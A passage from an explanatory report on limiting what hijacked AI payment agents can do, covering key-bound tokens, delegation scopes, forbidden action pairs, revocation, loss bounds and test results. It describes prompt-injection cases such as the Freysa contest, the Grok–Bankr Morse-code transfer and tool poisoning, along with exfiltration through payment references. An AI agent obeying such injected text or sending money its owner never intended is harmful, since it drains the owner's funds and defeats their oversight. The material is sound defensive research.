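A DPoP proof covers the address and type of a request but not its body, which contains the payee and the amount. A proof for "submit a payment" is therefore as valid for €9,000 as for €40. If the supplier agent can get such proofs from the signer, either the token itself has to contain the limits or the bank has to require a separate signature on each payment. The IETF's OAuth group discussed a rival proposal on 14 September 2026. It would use HTTP Message Signatures, which can also cover a hash of the body.

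Key-bound tokens should still expire quickly. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, says that DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. It also warns that companies often give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them.

### Naming the person and the agent

Suppose the agent logs in with the finance manager's password. The bank's records will then show that the manager made every payment, including the ones that she knew nothing about. NIST describes this kind of sharing as a common pattern. Some companies have responded by keeping agents out. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from customer accounts in October. (The article announces a product that offers an alternative, so it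 has a reason to present blocking as a poor choice.)

OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard since 2020, lets a token name both the manager and the agent. The agent's software submits a *subject token*, which identifies the manager, and an *actor token*, which identifies the agent. The token server checks whether the agent may act for the manager and returns a new token that names the manager as the subject and the agent as the actor. The bank can then let the manager change the list of payees but refuse the same request when the token also names the agent.

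If the agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the next token can record the whole chain by naming the second agent as the actor and nesting the first agent inside that entry. But Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording the chain does not narrow the permissions passed along it. The standard does not work out a smaller permission for each new agent, so somebody has to add that step. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes one Keycard product that is claimed to do this every time one agent delegates to another.

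### Limits that the relying party enforces

On the Ethereum blockchain, an ordinary account has a single key that can move everything in it. The network checks only the signature. A *smart account* is a program on the blockchain that holds the money and accepts only the requests its code allows. ERC-4337 is a common standard for such accounts.

The owner of a smart account can register a second key with less authority, often called a *session key*, for an agent to use. The account's code might accept this key only for three recipients, for at most $100 and until Friday. A thief who steals the session key is bound by these limits, whereas a thief with a copy of the supplier company's payment key can bypass all the signer's rules.

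Ethereum developers have proposed ERC-8196, a standard for accounts that agents use. The owner registers a policy that specifies the agent's address, the permitted actions, the permitted and blocked programs, a maximum value per transaction, and a start and end time. Each request must refer to a policy, and the owner can revoke a policy at any time.

An owner would need to read the proposal carefully. The daily limit is optional, and without it an agent could make any number of payments just under the maximum for a single payment. Both limits are in wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's own currency. A stablecoin payment normally moves no wei, because the amount is in the instructions to the stablecoin's program. An account that applied the limits literally would therefore accept a stablecoin payment of any size to a permitted program. The field `minVerificationScore` actually sets a maximum.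 Low scores mean low risk, and the account rejects agents that score above that maximum. An owner who set it high to be strict would admit riskier agents.

Payment companies are developing signed mandates for ordinary online shopping too. The 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) had two main kinds. A user who was present signed a cart mandate, which fixed the items and price, much like a payload commitment. A user who would be away signed an intent mandate, which set conditions for a later purchase. Mastercard has a compatible framework called Verifiable Intent. Both systems let other parties to the payment check what the user agreed to without relying on the agent's word.

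#### What a second checker adds

A second checker is most useful when the first one fails. If an attacker finds a copy of the payment key in an old backup, the bank can still refuse a payment of €5,000. The bank also sees every payment from the account, including those signed by another device, and its running total stays correct even if somebody restores the signer from a backup.

If the signer and the bank each wrongly accept one bad request in a hundred, and their failures are independent, only one bad request in 10,000 gets past both. In practice, their failures may be closely related. If one administrator can edit both copies of the payee list, an attacker who takes over that account can defeat both checks. If both apply the same rules, neither will stop the €480 payment to a listed supplier who is owed nothing.

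### Passing authority to another agent

The supplier agent might hand the catering invoices to a second agent. In Ganesan's design, the second agent's mandate (the child) must be a subset of the first agent's (the parent). For example, the child might allow payments of up to €200 to three of the approved payees until Friday. If it instead expired on 31 January, it would be invalid, because the parent expires on 31 December. A child that accepted a key at AL1 would also be invalid, because the parent requires AL2. A program can check these limits by comparing the two mandates, without asking either agent what it intends.

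The subset rule does not limit total spending. A parent that may spend €2,000 a day could create three children with the same limit. Each child's authority is within the parent's, but together the children could spend €6,000 a day. To prevent this, the signer or the bank has to keep one total for all of them, or subtract each child's allowance from the parent's.

#### Limits that shrink along a chain

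Muruaga's design, which exists as working code, puts a gateway between the agents and all their tools. The gateway stores a scope for each agent, consisting of the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle and the combinations of actions X that it may not take. When agent 1 delegates to agent 2, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

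(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent gets a permission only if it appears in both scopes, but it gets every prohibition that appears in either.

The gateway also limits how much damage an agent can do. Each resource r has a score b(r) between 0 and 1 for the harm that misusing it could cause. An agent with a ceiling β, in a chain that has already used up u, can reach r only if r is in its scope and

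b(r) ≤ β − u.

Muruaga gives sample scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. By default, each agent's ceiling is 70% of the ceiling of the agent above it. A first agent with a ceiling of 1 that has used nothing can reach any of the three. The second agent has a ceiling of 0.70, so it cannot reach the customer record. If it opens the shared document, which uses 0.40, and then delegates to a third agent with a ceiling of 0.49, the third agent has only 0.09 left and cannot even change the calendar.

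Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than the agent above it, because the child's list of resources is a subset of the parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits everything the parent has used. The ceiling minus the amount used (β − u) therefore cannot increase. The proof assumes that the gateway keeps a correct count and uses the same scores throughout the chain. If the ceilings do not fall, the theorem allows the last agent to reach as much as the first. It also compares only agents in a single chain, so it does not limit the combined damage from two agents working side by side.

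### Forbidden combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The supplier company might let an agent read the payroll file to answer questions from staff, and send email outside the company to answer suppliers. An injected instruction could make the agent use both permissions to send everyone's salary to a stranger. A check that evaluates one action at a time would allow each step.

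Muruaga's gateway records which types of action have taken place in a session. If a pair of types is forbidden, such as reading confidential data and sending data outside, an agent that has done one cannot do the other in that session. The signer could not enforce this rule alone, because the agent's file reads do not pass through it. The gateway has to handle every tool call, which makes it a much larger trusted component than a signer with three payment rules.

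A second theorem states that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome, under these conditions:

- Each forbidden outcome needs at least two particular types of action.
- X contains at least one necessary pair for every forbidden outcome.
- The gateway considers one action at a time.
- X does not change during the session.

To see why, suppose a forbidden outcome occurred. Then both actions in some pair in X must have taken place. But when the agent requested the second, the gateway had already recorded the first, so it would have refused the second. The third condition rules out the kind of race condition that can break a spending limit.

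The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in the second condition, because somebody has to think of every forbidden outcome. Muruaga tested the effect of an omission with InjecAgent, a public collection of test attacks. The full list of pairs stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was missing.

In another test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action into 609 runs of an agent, as if the model had already complied with the attack. Eighteen attacks succeeded. Four of them deleted files, because X did not contain the pair (read, delete). The list for those tasks had still scored 100% on the paper's measure of completeness, which counts only the outcomes that the author had listed. The other 14 successful attacks used the same type of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event.

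An attacker can also split the work into smaller steps, for example by copying a confidential file into a shared document and then sending the document to a colleague. Muruaga handles this with ordered lists of three or more actions. But the gateway's memory lasts only one session, so it does not stop an agent that reads the file in one session and sends it in the next, provided the agent can keep the contents between sessions.

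These rules also block some legitimate work. In tests with a live model, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve the actions that needed approval. Some loss is hard to avoid. The supplier agent, for example, must read invoices from strangers and then pay money, so the company cannot forbid that pair. Muruaga lets the person who starts a session exempt a pair in advance, but the exemption also applies to hostile invoices.

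### Taking authority back

The company discovers at 2 p.m. that its agent has been following malicious instructions in an invoice. The company can withdraw the agent's authority in several ways. The delays below are inferred from how each method works, not measured.

| Method | When it takes effect | What can still go through |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the mandate or token to expire | At a time fixed in advance | Anything within the limits, until that time |
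| Add the key to the bank's list of revoked keys | When every part of the bank that checks keys has the new list | Requests that the bank checks against an old copy |
| Delete the key from the signer | When the command reaches the signer | Payments already signed, bearer tokens already issued, and anything signed with a copy of the key |
| Revoke the policy on a smart account | When the network adds the request to the blockchain | Payments that the network processes first |

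Expiry is slow, but it needs no message, so it works even if the signer is offline or nobody notices the attack. It does need a trustworthy clock. The other methods can take effect within seconds, but only after somebody has noticed a problem and the message has arrived.

Tokens can also delay revocation, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. If the agent received a ten-minute token at 1:59 p.m. and the company revoked the agent's access at 2 p.m., such a service would accept the token until 2:09. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, but the agent has to renew them more often, and it stops working if the token server is down when it needs a new one.

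Each use of a key-bound token needs a new proof made with the key, so when the signer deletes the only copy of the key, the agent's existing tokens also stop working. A payment instruction that the signer has already signed can still be used, because it needs nothing more from the key. To stop it, the company has to ask the bank to reject it or rely on an expiry time in the instruction.

Ganesan's design revokes a key automatically if the mandate expires, the signer fails a new attestation or somebody breaks the chain of log entries. It also uses Shared Signals, a standard for passing security events between systems, to notify the signer if the company disables the agent in its identity system. The signer then destroys the agent's keys.

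Delegation makes withdrawal harder. The subset rule ensures that a child mandate expires no later than its parent, but it does not cancel the child if the company withdraws the parent early. The bank therefore needs to record which mandate each child came from and reject the child once the parent is withdrawn. Restoring the signer from a backup could also bring back a withdrawn mandate, just as it could bring back an old spending total.

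### Which standards are finished?

Several of the parts are finished standards. By November 2026, however, the work on combining them for agents consisted mainly of drafts.

| Work | What it does | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Names the person and the agent | IETF standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Describes detailed permissions | IETF standard, 2023 |
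| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties a token to a key | IETF standard, 2023 |
| Shared Signals 1.0 | Passes on revocations | Final OpenID specification, 2025 |
| WebAuthn Level 3 | Defines how websites use passkeys | World Wide Web Consortium standard, August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion Grant | Lets a company's identity system decide which services an agent may reach | IETF working-group draft |
| AIMS | Combines existing identity standards for agents | IETF working-group draft |
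| OAuth with HTTP Message Signatures | Offers an alternative to DPoP | Individual's draft, under discussion |
| AuthZEN profiles | Handle approvals and permission to use MCP tools | OpenID working-group drafts |
| FIDO specifications for agents | Cover authentication, delegation and payments | In development |
| ERC-8196 | Limits agents that use smart accounts | Proposal |

Anybody can submit an individual draft to the IETF, while a working-group draft is one that a working group has agreed to develop. Neither is a standard, and Flanagan notes that the OAuth group may discuss a proposal without having accepted it. The OpenID Foundation (2026) approved its two AuthZEN profiles as working-group drafts in June, which is also an early stage.

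The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced its work on agents in April 2026. Shikiar, its chief executive, writes that members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its authentication group, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent, but the alliance has not adopted either as a standard. According to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group will evaluate both and develop them further.

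NIST is at an even earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. About 650 responses arrived by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ganesan writes that the project has begun, but the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls it a potential project and asks for comments. NIST's separate guidance, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), was still a draft in August 2026, seven months after the comment period closed.

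Companies are moving ahead before these groups finish. In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra published version 0.1 of a Personal Agent Protocol, which lets a business identify a visiting agent and issue it a key-bound session. By early November, the identity company Descope had announced a product that supports it. Descope promotes the product partly by saying that customers will not have to keep up with changes to the draft.

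## What does the boundary prevent, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the supplier company has put all these measures in place. Its payment key is in a hardware device, the signer checks every request, and the finance manager can withdraw the agent's mandate. An attacker can still send an invoice, which the agent will read. The table shows what the attacker could achieve after taking full control of the agent.

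| Threat | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the payment key | Prevented | The key never crosses the boundary |
| Paying an unlisted account or exceeding a limit | Prevented | The signer refuses, and nothing else can sign |
| Replaying an old request or payment | Prevented | The signer and the bank reject numbers they have already accepted |
| Forging the signer's record | Prevented | The agent does not have the key that signs the log |
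| Paying a listed supplier who is owed nothing | Limited | The payment satisfies the policy, but the daily limit caps the loss |
| Splitting a large payment into small ones | Limited | Each part satisfies the policy, but every part counts towards the daily limit |
| Paying a false amount from an invoice | Limited | The signer knows its own limits but not what the company owes |
| Leaking invoices or payroll data | Untouched | Sending data needs no signature |
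| Deleting files | Untouched | Deleting a file needs no signature |
| Leaving a bill unpaid | Untouched | The signer acts only on requests |

An attack counts as "prevented" only if the signer works as designed and the agent has no other way to reach the key. For replays, the term also has a narrow meaning, because a manipulated agent can still request the same payment under a new number.

Sambrook and Sovio attacked their prototype's session controls directly, without an AI model. They tried to reuse a one-time key, alter an encrypted session token, replace the user's recorded instruction and obtain more signatures than the session allowed. They made 20 attempts of each kind, and all 80 failed. But these controls are fixed rules that should give the same result every time, so repeating an attack adds little evidence, and the test covered only these four kinds of attack. The evidence for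 a protected record is weaker, because Ganesan's signed log is only a design.

### Harm that needs no signature

When Claude Code leaked API keys through a `ping` command, the attack required no signature. A hidden sentence could also make the supplier agent email its invoices to a competitor or delete its order history, and the signer would never receive a request. The agent could even ignore a bill until the supplier stopped delivering.

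The company needs other controls for these threats, such as a sandbox that restricts the agent's files and network connections, or a gateway that forbids certain combinations of actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes between controlling whether an agent can read data and controlling where the data goes afterwards. The company can protect the payroll file by keeping it away from the agent, but it can't withhold the invoices, because the agent needs them for its work.

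A signed payment can also carry stolen data. If the agent writes the payment reference, it can copy a line from a confidential invoice into that field and send €1 to a complicit supplier on the company's list. The payment satisfies all three company rules. The signer could accept only references in a fixed format, such as an eight-digit invoice number, but the agent could still invent a number that encodes eight digits of stolen data.

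### From stealing the key to requesting a signature

An attacker who finds the payment key in a file needs to succeed only once. If a signer holds the key, the attacker has to get the agent to request a signature for every payment. Each request must satisfy the policy and leaves an entry in the log.

This attack is harder to profit from than stealing a key, but easier to attempt. A thief usually needs access to a machine that contains the key, whereas anyone who knows the company's email address can send an invoice.

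Sambrook and Sovio measured both kinds of attack. When they left a private key in a readable file, agents revealed it in 8 of 36 trials. Hardware storage removed this attack because there was no file to read. But when they kept the key in the keystore and switched off the software checks around it, hostile instructions still got the wrong document signed in 16 of 72 trials.

#### What the bank can conclude

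Let A be the set of payments that the policy allows, and I the set of payments that the company intends. If the signer works, a valid signature on a payment x proves that

x ∈ A.

The bank also wants to know whether x ∈ I. The signature can't prove this, because the signer checked the payment only against the policy.

Each set contains payments that the other lacks. A €480 payment to a listed supplier who is owed nothing is in A but not in I. The genuine €620 invoice is in I, but the company's original three rules exclude it from A. Tightening the rules removes some unwanted payments from A, but usually some legitimate ones too. An attacker who has turned the agent into a confused deputy looks for payments that are in A but not in I.

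### Losses without a stolen key

The best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency, where transfers are public and hard to reverse. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) notes that once a wallet has signed and sent a transfer, recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or law enforcement. Similar losses from ordinary bank accounts might never become public, so these cases do not show how common the problem is.

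#### Freysa, 2024

Freysa was an AI agent in a public contest that began on 22 November 2024. According to Bitcoinist, its only directive was to never transfer money. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to pay out would win the prize pool. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported 482 attempts by 195 players.

According to The Decoder, the player who wrote the winning message claimed to have administrator access and stopped the agent from displaying security warnings. The player then redefined `approveTransfer`, which paid money out, as a function for incoming payments, and announced a deposit of $100. The agent called the function to accept the deposit and sent the player its entire balance of 13.19 ETH, about $47,000.

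The directive was text for the model to interpret, so the player only had to change the interpretation. A signer would have decoded the transaction and found 13.19 ETH going out, however the model interpreted the function. A rule against all transfers would have stopped the payment but also made the prize impossible to win. A limit of 1 ETH a day would have reduced the first day's loss to 1 ETH.

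If the winning message was one of the 482, the agent refused about 99.8% of the attempts and still lost everything. The contest is weak evidence about current agents because the players had permission to attack and the model is now old. Freysa's developers ran further rounds, and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that people had won every game up to that point, taking more than $80,000.

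#### aixbt, 2025

aixbt is an AI bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets. In 2025 it sent an attacker about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* wrote that this looked like either a scam or an exploit. The bot's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". In this account, someone gained access to the bot's dashboard, and the bot sent the money after two malicious replies.

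If the account is right, the attacker had access to controls meant for the operator. Even a model that ignored every instruction hidden in a web page might have followed the attacker's order, because it came through the operator's channel.

A payee list in a separate signer would have stopped the transfer, and a spending limit would have stopped or reduced it, but only if nobody could change these rules from the dashboard. In *AESP*, the owner signs policy changes, which would meet this condition if the owner's key were not accessible through the same dashboard.

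#### Bankr, May 2026

Bankr is a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions described in ordinary language. It automatically creates a wallet for every account on X, the social network, that interacts with it. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's AI model, which replies to people's posts. On 4 May 2026, an attacker took tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000 from Grok's wallet. News reports describe four steps:

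1. The attacker gave the wallet a digital membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions.
2. The attacker posted a message on X with a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the instruction in plain English, addressed to Bankr's bot.
4. Bankr's bot treated Grok's post as an order and sent 3 billion tokens called DRB to the attacker.

The attacker's message has disappeared and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so the Morse code is known only from other posts. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker "identified" the membership token in the wallet, but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker supplied it.

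BeInCrypto quotes Bankr's statement that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". The attacker needed no private key. Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but that the developers left out the block when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block.

The original block on Grok would have stopped the transfer, and so would a list of permitted recipients. A spending limit could also have stopped it. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* describes default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, and the stolen tokens were worth at least 300 times as much. The page does not show whether these limits existed on 4 May, because it has no date, or whether they applied to Grok's wallet.

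The wallet also lacked a rule that only its operator could change its policy, so a stranger could increase its powers by giving it a membership token. The wallet may not have had an operator at all, in which case there was nobody to switch on optional protections. 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled it.

About 80% of the money was returned. According to BeInCrypto, a group representing DRB's holders said the attacker offered to return it only after the group had obtained his personal details.

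Bankr had a second incident on 19 May, when it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) put the losses at $170,000 or more and blamed misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But an AI agent's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence, and this one came from a reply that the bot had posted and a security researcher then quoted.

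The second incident may have involved stolen keys. One victim, Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) infers that the attacker reached the private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on clean devices and check for malware. A payee list or a limit in the signer would not have stopped a thief who had copied the keys.

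### How much can an attacker take?

If the signer enforces a spending limit, the company can calculate the most it could lose through the agent. Let D be the limit for each period, W the length of the period, and T the time from the attacker's first request until the signer stops signing for the agent. (T was the running total in the payment rules, but here it is a length of time.)

The answer depends on how the signer counts. With *fixed windows*, the count returns to zero at set times, such as midnight. An attack of length T can overlap at most ⌈T/W⌉ + 1 windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The attacker can spend D in each of them, so the loss is at most

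D(⌈T/W⌉ + 1).

Suppose the attack starts at 6 p.m. on Monday and the company stops it at 6 p.m. on Thursday. It lasts three days but overlaps four calendar days. With a limit of €2,000 a day, the attacker can take up to €8,000.

With a *rolling window*, the signer adds up everything it has signed in the previous 24 hours. Divide the same attack into three stretches of 24 hours. The signer allows no more than €2,000 in any of them, so the loss is at most €6,000. The general formula is

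D⌈T/W⌉.

The table applies both formulas to attacks of different lengths:

| Time until the signer stops | Fixed windows | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| 1 day | €4,000 | €2,000 |
| 3 days | €8,000 | €6,000 |
| 30 days | €62,000 | €60,000 |

The choice of window matters most for short attacks. With fixed daily windows, an attacker can take €2,000 just before midnight and another €2,000 just after. A rolling window prevents this, but the signer has to store the time of each payment. For an attack lasting a month, the choice hardly matters, and the company would gain much more by detecting the attack sooner.

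If nobody notices an attack, it can continue until the mandate expires. An attacker who started 92 days before the company's mandate expired could take up to €184,000, even with a rolling window. Faster revocation would not have helped in the case of Grok's wallet, because the attacker took the money in a single transfer.

The limit of €500 per payment does not appear in the formulas, so reducing it to €100 would leave the maximum loss unchanged. However, the attacker would need 20 payments a day to cause it instead of four, which might be easier to notice.

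#### What the calculation assumes

The formulas hold only under these conditions:

- The signer counts correctly, even when requests arrive together, and nobody can reset its total or its clock.
- All the money the agent can move passes through this signer, and any agents it delegates to share the same limit.
- Each signature can move only the amount that the signer counted, and only once.
- The amounts and the limit are in the same currency, or the signer has a reliable exchange rate.

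A payment that the signer signed before revocation may still reach the bank afterward. This does not raise the maximum, because the signer counted the payment when it signed.

The calculation also counts only the money paid, not the cost to the company of being unable to pay legitimate bills because the attacker had used up the budget. Nor does it work for signatures without an amount. The signer could cap the number of signatures instead, but an agent that publishes software needs only one signature to release a harmful version to everyone who installs it.

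#### What a payee list adds

The approved-payee list limits who can receive the money, but the maximum is still €6,000. A stranger who could otherwise take the full amount can only make the company overpay its own suppliers, and honest suppliers will usually return the money. To profit, the attacker has to be a listed supplier, have an accomplice at one, or control a supplier's bank account.

The company can reduce this risk with a separate limit for each supplier. If no supplier may receive more than €500 in any 24 hours, an attacker who controls one listed account can take €1,500 in three days instead of €6,000. An attacker who controls two can take €3,000.

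The list then becomes a target. The attacker might write the finance manager a convincing letter about a supplier's new bank account, instead of hiding a sentence in an invoice. Bankr offers a list of permitted recipients with a "cooldown period", which presumably delays payments to new addresses. A two-day delay would give somebody time to call the supplier on a known number.

The list should also contain account numbers, because a name can stay the same while the account behind it changes. Sambrook and Sovio describe a similar flaw, called MCPoison, in a code editor. Once a user had approved a tool's settings, the editor accepted any later settings under the same name, so an attacker could replace the approved command with a harmful one.

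### When the policy does not match the intention

The hardest gap to close is between the policy and what the company wants, because the signer can apply the policy correctly and still sign the wrong payment. The cause can be a flawed rule, bad data or an error in translating an instruction into rules.

#### Many small permitted actions

A patient attacker can stay below the daily limit and may avoid notice for much longer by taking less each day. If the agent sends an extra €40 to a dishonest supplier every working day, the payments look ordinary, but they add up to €10,000 after 250 working days.

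The amount an attacker can take quietly depends on the gap between the daily limit and normal spending. If the company usually spends €1,400 a day, an attacker can add up to €600 a day without blocking any legitimate payments. Taking more would leave some suppliers unpaid, and they would complain.

The company could therefore add limits over longer periods. A limit of €15,000 in any 30 days would reduce the maximum loss in a 30-day attack from €60,000 to €15,000. But the limit would apply to legitimate payments as well as theft. If the company spends €1,400 on each of about 21 working days, it needs over €29,000 a month, so the limit would block some of its own payments.

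#### False input data

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Suppose a supplier delivers five chairs and sends an invoice for ten. The invoice contains no hidden instructions and the agent copies the amount correctly, so even a model immune to prompt injection would request payment for all ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that bad data can poison an agent's actions this way, through the values the agent passes to its tools, even if the model never follows an outsider's instruction.

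A human clerk could fall for the same invoice, so companies check invoices against the order and a record of the delivery. The signer could do the same if the agent cannot edit those records. If the warehouse recorded a delivery of five chairs, the signer would refuse to pay for ten.

A digital signature on the invoice would help less. It could prove that the invoice came from the supplier, but the supplier can still sign a false invoice. Similarly, the paper notes that authenticating signed documentation establishes its origin, but not whether its content is safe or correct.

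False data can also reach the signer. Agentic Wallet's *Security Architecture* describes a system in which a separate service holds an agent's keys and signs its cryptocurrency transactions. Its developers say the policy limits the damage from a compromised agent. But the system trusts the servers that report the blockchain's state, and the developers exclude manipulation of those reports from the threats they address.

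Suppose a signer has a limit of €500 but makes payments in a cryptocurrency, so it needs an exchange rate to check the limit. If an attacker makes the currency appear to be worth a tenth of its real value, the signer will approve a payment worth €5,000. The source of the exchange rate is therefore part of the trusted computing base, as is any other source of facts the signer uses in its checks.

#### Turning instructions into rules

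The finance manager might describe the agent's job as "pay our suppliers what we owe them, and ask me about anything unusual". The three payment rules don't define what the company owes or what counts as unusual. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "sensitive" and "harmful" as similar examples. Their meaning depends on context, and the formal languages used for security policies can't express it.

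Researchers have made more progress on enforcing rules than on deriving them from instructions. Several systems can enforce a formal policy exactly. Others use a language model to translate an instruction into a formal policy, usually without checking the translation. A system that combined the two could therefore reliably enforce a policy that doesn't match the instruction.

The paper would call a translation correct only if the original text and the formal policy allowed and refused the same actions in every situation the system could reach. For example, an agent with the instruction "pay each supplier up to €500" might ask to pay one supplier €300 in the morning and another €300 in the afternoon. The signer should allow both if the limit applies to each payment, but refuse the second if it applies to each day. The instruction doesn't specify which, so nobody can prove that a policy based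 on either reading matches it. An AI model could guess, but its judgement would again be only probably correct.

The paper divides the problem into three parts, all of them unsolved:

1. **Fixing the vocabulary.** Somebody has to define terms such as "supplier", "owed" and "trusted website" in a way that a program can check.
2. **Checking the translation.** Restricting how people write instructions might make the check more reliable. For example, a form could ask for a supplier, an amount and a period.
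3. **Limiting the error.** If the translation can't be perfect, its users need to know how far it might be from the original, and they need to update it as the task changes.

Agents with narrow jobs avoid much of this difficulty. The makers of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. A general assistant may get a different task in every conversation, so it needs a new policy each time. The supplier agent is more like the phone app. Its job changes little from day to day, and the finance manager can write and read its rules herself.

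Explicit rules also help after something goes wrong. If the company discovers payments for goods that never arrived, it can add a rule that requires a delivery record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that narrowing a policy keeps all its earlier prohibitions in force, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the system still enforces them correctly. Bankr lost its block on Grok's replies because a rewrite did not meet that condition. The supplier company should therefore keep a list of requests that its signer must refuse, and test all of them whenever it changes the software.

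## What have tests of the boundary found?

The most direct evidence about a signer with a hardware keystore comes from Sambrook and Sovio, who published tests of their own prototype in August 2026. They gave AI agents ordinary signing tasks, such as checking a contract and signing it, and planted hostile instructions in the files that the agents read. The wording came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and booking travel while attackers try to hijack them. Each planted message claimed to come from the user and told the agent to do something else before its task. The attacker had four goals:

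- Get the agent to sign a budget file.
- Get it to sign a tampered contract.
- Get it to sign an extra file before starting the real task.
- Get it to reveal the private key.

The researchers combined three tasks with four goals to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models, for 144 trials without their protections and another 144 with them. In the protected trials, the operator had registered a hash of the correct document in advance (a payload commitment). Attacks succeeded in 26 of the unprotected trials (18.1%) and in none of the protected ones.

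| Model | Wrong file signed | Extra file signed first | Key revealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 48 |
| All three, protected | 0 of 72 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 144 |

(Some of the counts for single models come from subtracting published figures from published totals.)

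The unprotected models failed in very different ways. Qwen often signed the wrong file but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek did nearly the opposite. Results for a single model also differed between hosting providers. The attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b was 14.6% here, but 21.7% in an earlier run through another provider.

### Two baselines

The total of 26 combines two different comparisons. In the 108 trials with a signing goal, the key was in the keystore whether or not the protections were on, and the researchers switched off only the software checks around it. Attacks succeeded in 18 of these trials, so keeping the key in a keystore did not stop an attacker from misusing it.

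In the other 36 trials, the attacker wanted the key itself, and the researchers instead moved the key from a readable file to the keystore. The score of 0 out of 36 with the key protected therefore follows from the design and would have been the same with any model.

The attack trials used SoftHSM, the software imitation, rather than real hardware. Sambrook and Sovio argue that a real TPM would have changed only the speed, which is reasonable because the hash check runs before the request reaches the device. But the trials did not test whether anyone can extract a key from a real device.

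### Hostile tool descriptions

Hostile text can also reach an agent through its tools. An MCP server describes each of its tools, and the agent reads these descriptions to decide which ones to call. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in these descriptions, which is called *tool poisoning*.

Sambrook and Sovio began with MCPTox, a public collection of poisoned descriptions for general tools such as file access and email. Without any defence, the three models followed them in 74 of 180 trials. The researchers then rewrote these attacks for signing tools, and only 5 of 96 succeeded. So they wrote three new descriptions to redirect a signature to the wrong file. These worked in 17 of 27 trials without the checks and in none of 27 with a registered hash. The hash check examines the document the agent tries to sign, so it works the same way whether the bad instruction came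 from an email or a tool.

The researchers also tested a case where the operator could not name the document in advance because the agent had to go through an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. Without the checks, attacks succeeded in 56 of 60 trials on two models. When any request without a registered hash had to wait for a person to review it, none of 60 attacks succeeded. Nobody was there to review the requests, so they timed out, and the researchers counted them as blocked.

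### Legitimate tasks and speed

A signer that refused every request would also allow no successful attacks, so the researchers gave each model four legitimate tasks. The models completed all 20 tasks they attempted, but 10 of those ran with the checks switched off. Only the other 10 show whether the checks interfere with legitimate tasks. Even if those runs were independent, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 72%.

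One of the legitimate tasks, the inbox task, needed a person's approval, which the test program granted automatically. In the attack trials, approval requests timed out. The attacks on the inbox task would have got their signatures if the program had approved those requests too, and the legitimate task would have failed if its request had timed out. The results therefore show that the prototype waits for approval when it should, but no person judged which requests to approve.

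The researchers also measured the delay, first for one request and then with 20 agents signing at once:

| Setup | One request | Average with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Software keys | About 10 ms | 168 ms |
| Software keys and an AI judge | About 1.1 seconds | 23.6 seconds |
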